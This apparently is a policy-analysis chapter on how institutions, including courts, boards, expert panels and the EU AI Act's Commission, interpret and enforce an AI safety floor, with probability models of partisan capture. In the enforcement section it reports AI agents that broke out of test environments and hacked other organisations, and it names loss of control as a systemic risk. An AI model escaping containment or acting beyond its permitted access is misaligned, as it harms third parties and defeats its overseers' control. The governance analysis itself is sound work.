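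In this model, insulation makes an agency harder for a president to control. A president has limited time and political capital, and each further step away from the agency's position takes more of both than the last, so insulation most restrains the presidents who want the largest changes. The same reasoning applies to *t*, the acceptable level of risk, if the two parties want very different levels and most voters want something in between.

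Stephenson found that some insulation from the president is better than none unless presidents' preferences match voters' perfectly. The best amount is smaller when the agency is badly biased or when policy must change suddenly. AI policy often must, so even by his argument, an interpreter that no president could influence would be a poor choice. Staggered terms with for-cause removal come closer to what he recommends, because they let a president change the agency's direction, but only slowly.

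This is a useful answer to Roberts, but it supports only part of a safety floor's purpose. Stephenson judges institutions by how closely they follow what most voters want now, while the drafters of a floor want it to hold even if most voters later want less protection.

### Seats and elections

How soon a new party can control an interpreter depends largely on how its members gain and lose their seats:

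| Interpreter | Seats a new party can expect to fill in four years | When it could gain a majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five-member board, five-year terms, for-cause removal | 4, if members serve full terms | When the first, second or third term ends |
| The same board with removal at will | Up to 5 | Immediately, by firing opponents |
| Nine-member court with life tenure | About 1.4, at the US Supreme Court's recent rate | After one vacancy or after decades, depending on the starting split |
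| US House of Representatives | All 435 are up for election twice | At the next election |

On the protected board, one term ends each year. If earlier presidents filled every seat with opponents, a new president gains a majority when the third term ends. A party-balance rule shortens the wait. The FTC's five seats typically split three to two in favour of the president's party, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. A new president from the other party starts with two allies and needs to replace only one of three opponents. If the terms end in random order, the new president has a 60% chance of gaining a majority with the first vacancy and a 90% chance of having one by the second.

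Commissioners often leave before their terms end. In *Disappearing Commissioners* (2024), Feinstein and Zaring studied 684 members of eleven US commissions and found that members other than the chair stayed an average of 6.0 years in the 1980s but 3.9 in the 2010s. If all five members of a board stay 3.9 years on average, about five seats open during a four-year presidency, compared with about three at a six-year average.

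If a president can remove board members without cause, he can fire three opponents on his first day and let his two allies run the board, provided its rules allow two members to act. Something close to this happened at the Consumer Product Safety Commission, as Piper describes in *Dismantling Independence*, written for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that promotes effective government. President Trump fired the commission's three Democrats in May 2025. One of the two Republicans then resigned, which left the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, to make every decision alone. Under Feldman, the commission changed its cost-benefit analysis in a way that puts a lower value on children's lives. This makes safety rules harder to justify, which in effect raises *t* without changing the statute.

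Control of the Supreme Court changes much more slowly. From 1981 to January 2025, presidents appointed 15 new justices in eleven four-year terms. Three of those terms had no appointments, and Trump's first had three. At the average rate, replacing five justices takes about 15 years. Justices also tend to retire under presidents they like, and only five of the 15 new justices replaced someone appointed by a president of the other party.

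This makes the Court steady but not balanced. Justices appointed by Republican presidents have held a majority since 1970, except for about a year when the Court was evenly split after Antonin Scalia died in 2016. If such a majority adopted a partisan reading of a safety floor, that reading could last for a generation. When the justices are closely divided, a single appointment can also change the result, as the abortion cases showed.

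Control of the House can change even when most members who seek re-election win, because a party needs only enough new seats to reach 218. The majority changed parties at five of the 16 elections from 1994 to 2024, after Democrats had held it for 40 straight years. If a simple House majority could reinterpret a floor, a new majority would have had the chance to do so roughly every six years.

### Requiring two bodies to agree

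Suppose that at each of five changes of government, the new party asks one body to accept a partisan reading, and the body agrees with probability 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that the body refuses all five times is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that it accepts at least once is about 83%. To lower that chance, drafters could require two bodies to accept a new reading.

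Now suppose the reading takes effect only if a second body, equally likely to accept it, also agrees. If the two decide independently, the probability that both accept is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Over five changes of government, the chance of at least one joint acceptance is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%.

If the two bodies always vote the same way, perhaps because one party controls both, the second adds nothing and the chance returns to 83%. With a correlation of 0.5, halfway between independence and perfect agreement, part of the benefit remains and the chance is about 66%.

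The second body also blocks some honest updates. If the regulator in case C has good evidence about automated AI research, and each body independently accepts its reading 80% of the time, both accept it 64% of the time. The regulator can try again, but the danger may grow in the meantime. In this example, the second body cuts the chance of a partisan reading at any one change of government by 70% and the chance of an honest update by 20%. Whether the second body is useful overall depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to accept a false one.

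### When adding experts helps

Drafters could instead put more experts on a single body. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved his jury theorem, which holds that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a group grows if each member is more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly and the members' errors are independent. If each expert has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether a model helps novices build a weapon, a majority vote of five experts will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote of nine about 90%.

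The theorem also implies that a majority can be less accurate than a single expert. If each expert has a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as the probability (*p*) and severity (*s*) of a harm. A larger panel can't discover the right value of *t*, though it may represent more people's preferences.

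Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose that half the time all the experts rely on the same laboratory test and give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. The rest of the time they judge separately, and each is right 70% of the time. A majority of five is then right about 77% of the time, and adding experts cannot raise that above 85%, because the whole panel is wrong whenever the shared test is wrong.

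Appointment by the same president has a similar effect on politically disputed questions. If a president chooses five people because they all agree with his reading of "unsafe", their votes are not independent. Party-balance rules are meant to prevent this. *Partisan Balance with Bite* quotes a complaint in a 1976 report for a Senate committee that presidents of both parties had avoided choosing "bona fide, honest-to-God" members of the other party, but it presents evidence that this is less common now. Even so, if three members always vote together against the other two, the board is no more reliable than a single expert.

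Members can also lose their independence after they join. Feinstein and Zaring describe how the chairs of many commissions gained control of staff, budgets and voting agendas. One chair of the Federal Communications Commission barred career staff from talking to the other commissioners without his approval. A 1976 law that requires commissions to meet in public gave chairs another reason to consult their staff instead of their colleagues. If an AI safety board were run this way, all five members might make the same mistake because they had read the same briefing.

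### Inaction, emergencies and readings that stick

The two-body example concerns expansion, which requires agreement to a new reading. Contraction often requires only that officials do nothing. Suppose a dangerous model stays on sale unless both bodies find that it falls below the floor, and at each change of government each body has a 30% chance of becoming unwilling to act for political reasons. The chance that at least one is unwilling is 51% at each change and about 97% over five changes, compared with 83% over five changes for a single body. A second body therefore makes partisan expansion less likely but contraction more likely.

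A board with too few members to act can have the same effect. Piper reports that Trump's firings left two federal boards that hear employment disputes unable to decide cases for several months. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Congress can still require a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission acts. On a board split three to two, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from the minority party. But a president who wanted no enforcement could then block action by firing the minority members and leaving their seats empty.

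Emergencies can arise between changes of government. A company might discover a dangerous ability in a model a week before release, when a board has two vacancies and a court case would take months. Stephenson treats a sudden new danger like a sudden change in voters' wishes, so under his model the president should then have more control. That makes sense if the president responds to the danger honestly, but an official who can act alone within hours can also do so on a pretext.

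The 83% figure also doesn't show how long a partisan reading lasts. If each government starts afresh, a partisan reading has only a 30% chance of being in force under any particular government. If a reading stays in force once a body has accepted it, as a court's precedent often does, it has an 83% chance of being in force after the fifth change. Companies may also build their testing around the reading and then lobby to keep it. If undoing it needs the consent of both bodies, either one can keep it in place after the party that wanted it has lost power.

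## Dividing the decision among several bodies

Two bodies that must both approve the same reading can block each other. Another arrangement gives each body a different part of the decision. Experts estimate the probability and severity of a harm (*p* and *s*), the legislature sets the acceptable level of risk (*t*), and judges decide which harms the text covers (*H*). A party that captured one body would control only part of a safety determination, but the arrangement works only if people can tell the parts apart.

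### Whether fact and value come apart

In 1983 the US National Research Council studied a similar plan for toxic chemicals at Congress's request. An independent body would have assessed the risks and left agencies to decide what to do about them. The council advised agencies to keep the two tasks distinct in their thinking but not to put them in separate organisations. Assessors had to fill gaps in the science with assumptions, such as how to estimate the effects of small doses in people from those of large doses in rats, and they couldn't choose between assumptions on the evidence alone.

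Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relationship between science and law, went further in *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a book about scientists who advised US regulators. She argued that their advice always mixed science with policy judgement, and that procedures requiring a strict separation often caused more conflict than ones that let scientists and officials work out the boundary themselves.

Some arithmetic shows how values enter. Suppose that after testing, there is a probability *x* that a model really does help novices build a weapon, and an expert must call it dangerous or safe. If a missed danger costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, calling the model safe has an expected cost of *xM* and calling it dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − *x*)*F*. The expert should therefore call it dangerous when

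*x* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

An expert who thinks a missed danger and a false alarm are equally bad will call a system dangerous if the probability of danger is above 50%, while one who thinks a missed danger is 99 times worse will do so above 1%. If the probability is 10%, they give opposite answers from the same data.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists should report the probability and let others decide. Expert panels should do this, because it removes much of the problem. But the probability they report also depends on earlier choices, such as which novices to recruit and whether to test the model with its safeguards removed.

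European regulation of pesticides shows both difficulties. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the EU's food safety authority found it unlikely to cause cancer in people. The cancer agency used only publicly available studies and looked at commercial weedkillers as well as the pure chemical. The EU's reviewers also used manufacturers' unpublished studies and concentrated on the pure chemical. In 2023 national governments couldn't gather the required majority for or against renewing glyphosate's approval, so the European Commission had to decide, and it renewed the approval for ten years.

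An imperfect separation can still help. The National Research Council recommended that agencies write down their standard assumptions before anyone knows whose product will benefit. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by deciding beforehand whether evaluators must test models without safeguards and whether to use the high or low end of an uncertain estimate.

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses American delegation law to ask how much of AI governance people should hand over to AI systems. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and Caputo suggests similar limits for AI. An AI system could do the technical research behind a risk threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result. The same rule would be sensible for a panel of human experts, which would propose a threshold for someone voters can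 identify to accept or reject.

### How the EU divides the decision

The EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are the closest working example. The legislature defined "systemic risk" broadly and left most of the remaining decisions to the Commission:

| Change | Who makes it | Who can stop it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| A new definition of "systemic risk" | The European Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Either of them, by refusing to agree |
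| A new computing threshold or new criteria for choosing models | The Commission, by a delegated act | The Parliament or the Council |
| Adding one model to the class | The Commission | Nobody, though the company can sue afterwards |
| A demand to reduce a risk or withdraw a model | The Commission | Nobody, though the company can sue afterwards |

The legislature has shown that it can change the Act fairly quickly. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) became law eight months after the Commission proposed it. It widened the Act by banning AI systems that are meant to produce sexual images of children or of people who haven't consented, or that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. It also narrowed the term "safety component", partly to keep features that only add convenience or efficiency out of the high-risk class, but it did not change the definition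 of "systemic risk".

A delegated act lets the Commission change technical parts of a law without a new vote in the legislature. A model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to be in the systemic-risk class, and the Commission can change that figure by delegated act. Under Article 97 of the Act, the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the deadline. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. But an objection needs a majority of all members of the Parliament or a qualified majority of governments in the Council, so the change takes effect if neither body reaches its required majority.

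The Parliament and the Council therefore have a veto over a computing threshold but none over more sensitive decisions about individual models. Under Article 52, the Commission can place a model in the class on its own initiative, using criteria it can update by delegated act. The company can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons. Once a model is in the class, the Commission can evaluate it, and under Article 93 it needs only a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to demand safeguards. A Commission that wanted to treat election lies as a systemic risk, as in case A, could start with these powers without changing the law.

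It could also begin with the code of practice that most leading developers have signed. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website run by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. A change to the code's list could therefore matter more to those companies than a change to the Act. The Parliament and the Council can't veto changes to the list.

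The Act's scientific panel of experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of members to approve an alert. Members can't work for AI providers, and no EU country can have more than three of them, so it would be hard for one national party to fill the panel with its supporters. But the Commission's own staff run the panel's secretariat. Members also serve two-year terms that end together, and the Commission decides whether to renew them, so a member who hopes for another term has a reason not to embarrass the Commission.

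The AI Office, which receives the alerts, is part of the Commission, and Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these rules. The same institution therefore appoints the experts, answers their warnings, interprets the definition in practice and punishes companies. This concentration of power is less of a partisan danger than it would be in Washington, because each of the 27 member states nominates one commissioner, the commissioners come from rival parties, and no single election replaces them all. But the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, which gives it political reasons to be lenient with an American company whatever the experts think.

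A company can challenge a Commission decision in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Judges would interpret "systemic risk" themselves but would usually defer to the Commission on complex science. They can also annul a decision if the Commission used a power for a purpose other than its official one. This ground, called "misuse of powers", is the EU's nearest equivalent to pretext review. When the Commission imposes a fine, judges can re-examine the whole decision and change the amount.

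These safeguards work mainly against attempts to expand the meaning of "systemic risk". Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert, but it does not have to. The AI Office has two weeks to act on a complete alert or close it. The panel's rules require the Office to give reasons for refusing to help the panel get information from a company, but not for closing an alert. A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, but it would struggle to win where the law leaves the choice to the Commission. Someone who wanted to narrow the meaning of "systemic risk" could therefore close one alert after another with little legal risk.

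### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, having said beforehand that talks with companies would remain "a first tool of choice". In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about AI agents that had broken out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the decision could slip to January, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

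The main dispute is about *H*. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Legal experts have questioned this, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from tests. The Commission will decide these questions first, and judges may correct it years later. If the exemption applies, the Act, like the imagined ban on releases, misses much of case C.

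The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers well. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the most capable models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It treats the EU's law on large online platforms as the closest precedent. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 but did not fine it until December 2025.

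### Rules for changing a reading

Drafters could improve on the EU's arrangement by setting rules for changing an interpretation. One option is to require two bodies, such as the regulator and the expert panel, to agree to any expansion. As the earlier probability example showed, this helps only if no single party controls both bodies, and it blocks some honest updates. The default also matters a great deal. In a deadlocked system, the EU's rule favours whoever proposes changes, because delegated acts take effect if the legislature does nothing. An agreement rule would favour whoever prefers the existing interpretation, because an update would fail if the second body did nothing.

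American law makes such a rule harder to adopt. *Trump v. Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect members of a body from dismissal by the president if that body only investigates and informs. If the panel's consent became legally necessary, judges might well decide that its members exercise executive power and that the president can dismiss them. The panel would then lose the independence that made its veto worth having.

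Another option is to make the regulator publish its evidence before it recognizes a new route to the harm. Outsiders could then test the claim, and judges would have a record to review. In American law, judges generally uphold an agency's decision only on the reasons it gave at the time, so a published record would also stop officials from inventing a better reason after someone sues. But the best evidence about a dangerous model may show people how to misuse it. Officials could publish the conclusion, the range of estimates and the main assumptions, and show the rest to a judge in private. A regulator that has to document everything may also put off acting.

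Legislators can also write the standard of review into the statute, so that a later court can't change who interprets the floor in the way the Supreme Court did when it overruled *Chevron*. Congress did this in 2010 for a banking regulator that can override state consumer laws. Congress told judges to weigh the regulator's decisions much as in *Skidmore* and required substantial evidence to support them. A floor could also require substantial evidence for findings about *p* and *s*, though judges would still have to decide what counts as substantial.

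New readings could also expire unless the legislature confirms them. In Britain, ministers' regulations for public health emergencies can take effect at once but lapse after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both houses of Parliament approve them. Ministers imposed England's first COVID lockdown on March 26, 2020, and the House of Commons didn't debate the regulations until May 4, by which time ministers had already amended them. The confirming vote therefore came too late to influence the most important decision. Expiry has one advantage for an entrenched floor, because when a reading lapses, the text keeps the meaning the supermajority gave it. But a party with a simple majority could confirm its own partisan readings, and a higher threshold would let a minority block honest ones by staying away from the vote. In the United States, confirmation would also need the president's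 signature or a veto override under *Chadha*.

These rules do little to prevent the floor from shrinking unless drafters apply them to narrowing it as well as expanding it. A regulator would then need the same evidence and approvals to remove a danger from the floor as to add one. The EU's 2026 amendments go further in one respect, because they let the Commission relax some duties for AI in regulated products only where other EU law protects people at least as well and the overall level of protection doesn't fall.

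Inaction is harder to regulate than a formal decision. A floor could require the regulator to answer every panel warning by a deadline and let people sue over the answer or the lack of one. *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows that this can work. Campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency in 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, and the Bush administration refused in 2003. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that judges could review the refusal and that the agency had to base its reasons on the statute's criteria, not general policy preferences. The agency found in 2009, under a new president and ten years after the petition, that the gases endanger the public.

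Equal hurdles also preserve mistakes. If careful trials showed that a kind of model gave novices no real help with weapons, a rival company or a nervous minority could still keep it banned for years.

### Cases A, B and C under a combined design

Suppose a country puts most of these rules together in its ban on "an unreasonable risk of mass-casualty harm":

1. The legislature writes the harm and a numerical limit on risk into the entrenched text.
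2. An expert panel estimates the risk from any proposed new route to that harm and publishes its range, assumptions and dissents.
3. The regulator can add the route only if a majority of the panel finds that it exceeds the limit.
4. The addition takes effect at once but lapses after 18 months unless three-fifths of the legislature confirm it.
5. Removing a route needs the same approvals. If the regulator rejects a panel finding, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, and anyone affected can sue.
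6. Judges interpret the harm themselves but accept findings that have substantial evidence behind them.
7. In an emergency, the regulator alone can block a model for 30 days.

The government in case A, which wants the floor to cover election misinformation, has almost no evidence to show the panel, so an honest panel would refuse. If the government had packed the panel, judges could still reject the finding, and the opposition could probably stop the confirming vote. The design therefore makes it hard for the government to establish a lasting reading of the floor. But the government may not need a lasting one, because it could use the emergency power three weeks before an election, and people would have voted by the time the order expired.

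Case B, which covers ideologically biased output, would fail in front of the panel for the same reason. The government would have a better chance with a side deal. In the EU, a company under investigation can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding in return for closing the investigation. A company with a real flaw in its virus safeguards might agree to retrain its model's political answers as well if officials hinted that this would end the investigation sooner. The deal would produce no new reading of the floor for anyone to review. Drafters could require every commitment to address the danger in the panel's finding, but they couldn't stop officials from asking for favours in private.

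In case C, the regulator wants to cover systems that automate AI research. The panel might put the yearly risk of a catastrophe between one in a thousand and one in ten million. If the legal limit were one in a hundred thousand, the outcome would depend on which end of the range the panel used, so setting *t* in law would have shifted the dispute to *p*. The legal text could require the panel to use the cautious end, but then almost any poorly understood technology would exceed the limit.

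Even if the panel approves C, the regulator and the judges must also accept it, and three-fifths of the legislature must confirm it. If each of the four bodies independently let an honest update through 80% of the time, only 41% of honest updates would pass all four. AI companies would know that the reading might lapse in 18 months and could wait for that to happen. And if the regulator answered to a president who thought the danger was a hoax, it could reject the panel's finding with a plausible explanation, and a lawsuit challenging the rejection might outlast several generations of models.

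Dividing the decision also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. If a disaster followed that rejection, the panel could say it had warned everyone, the regulator could cite the width of the panel's range, and legislators could say nobody had asked them to vote. Something similar happened in Flint, Michigan, where state and federal officials shared responsibility for safe drinking water. The Environmental Protection Agency issued an emergency order over lead in the city's water in January 2016. Its inspector general later found that the agency had enough authority and information to issue the order seven months earlier, but that its regional office had believed the state's actions prevented it from stepping in. A floor should therefore name one official who must decide when the others disagree or stay silent, although that official then becomes the one a party most wants to control.

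Emergencies remain the hardest problem, because a regulator that has to wait for a panel vote can't stop a model that is already helping someone build a weapon. But the American government's order of June 2026 kept two Anthropic models offline for only 18 days, so an official with the power to issue 30-day orders could have done the same without consulting the panel or the legislature. Drafters could require the regulator to show a judge its evidence within two days and bar it from renewing an order on the same grounds. The judge would then have 48 hours to decide whether a danger that only the government had tested was real.
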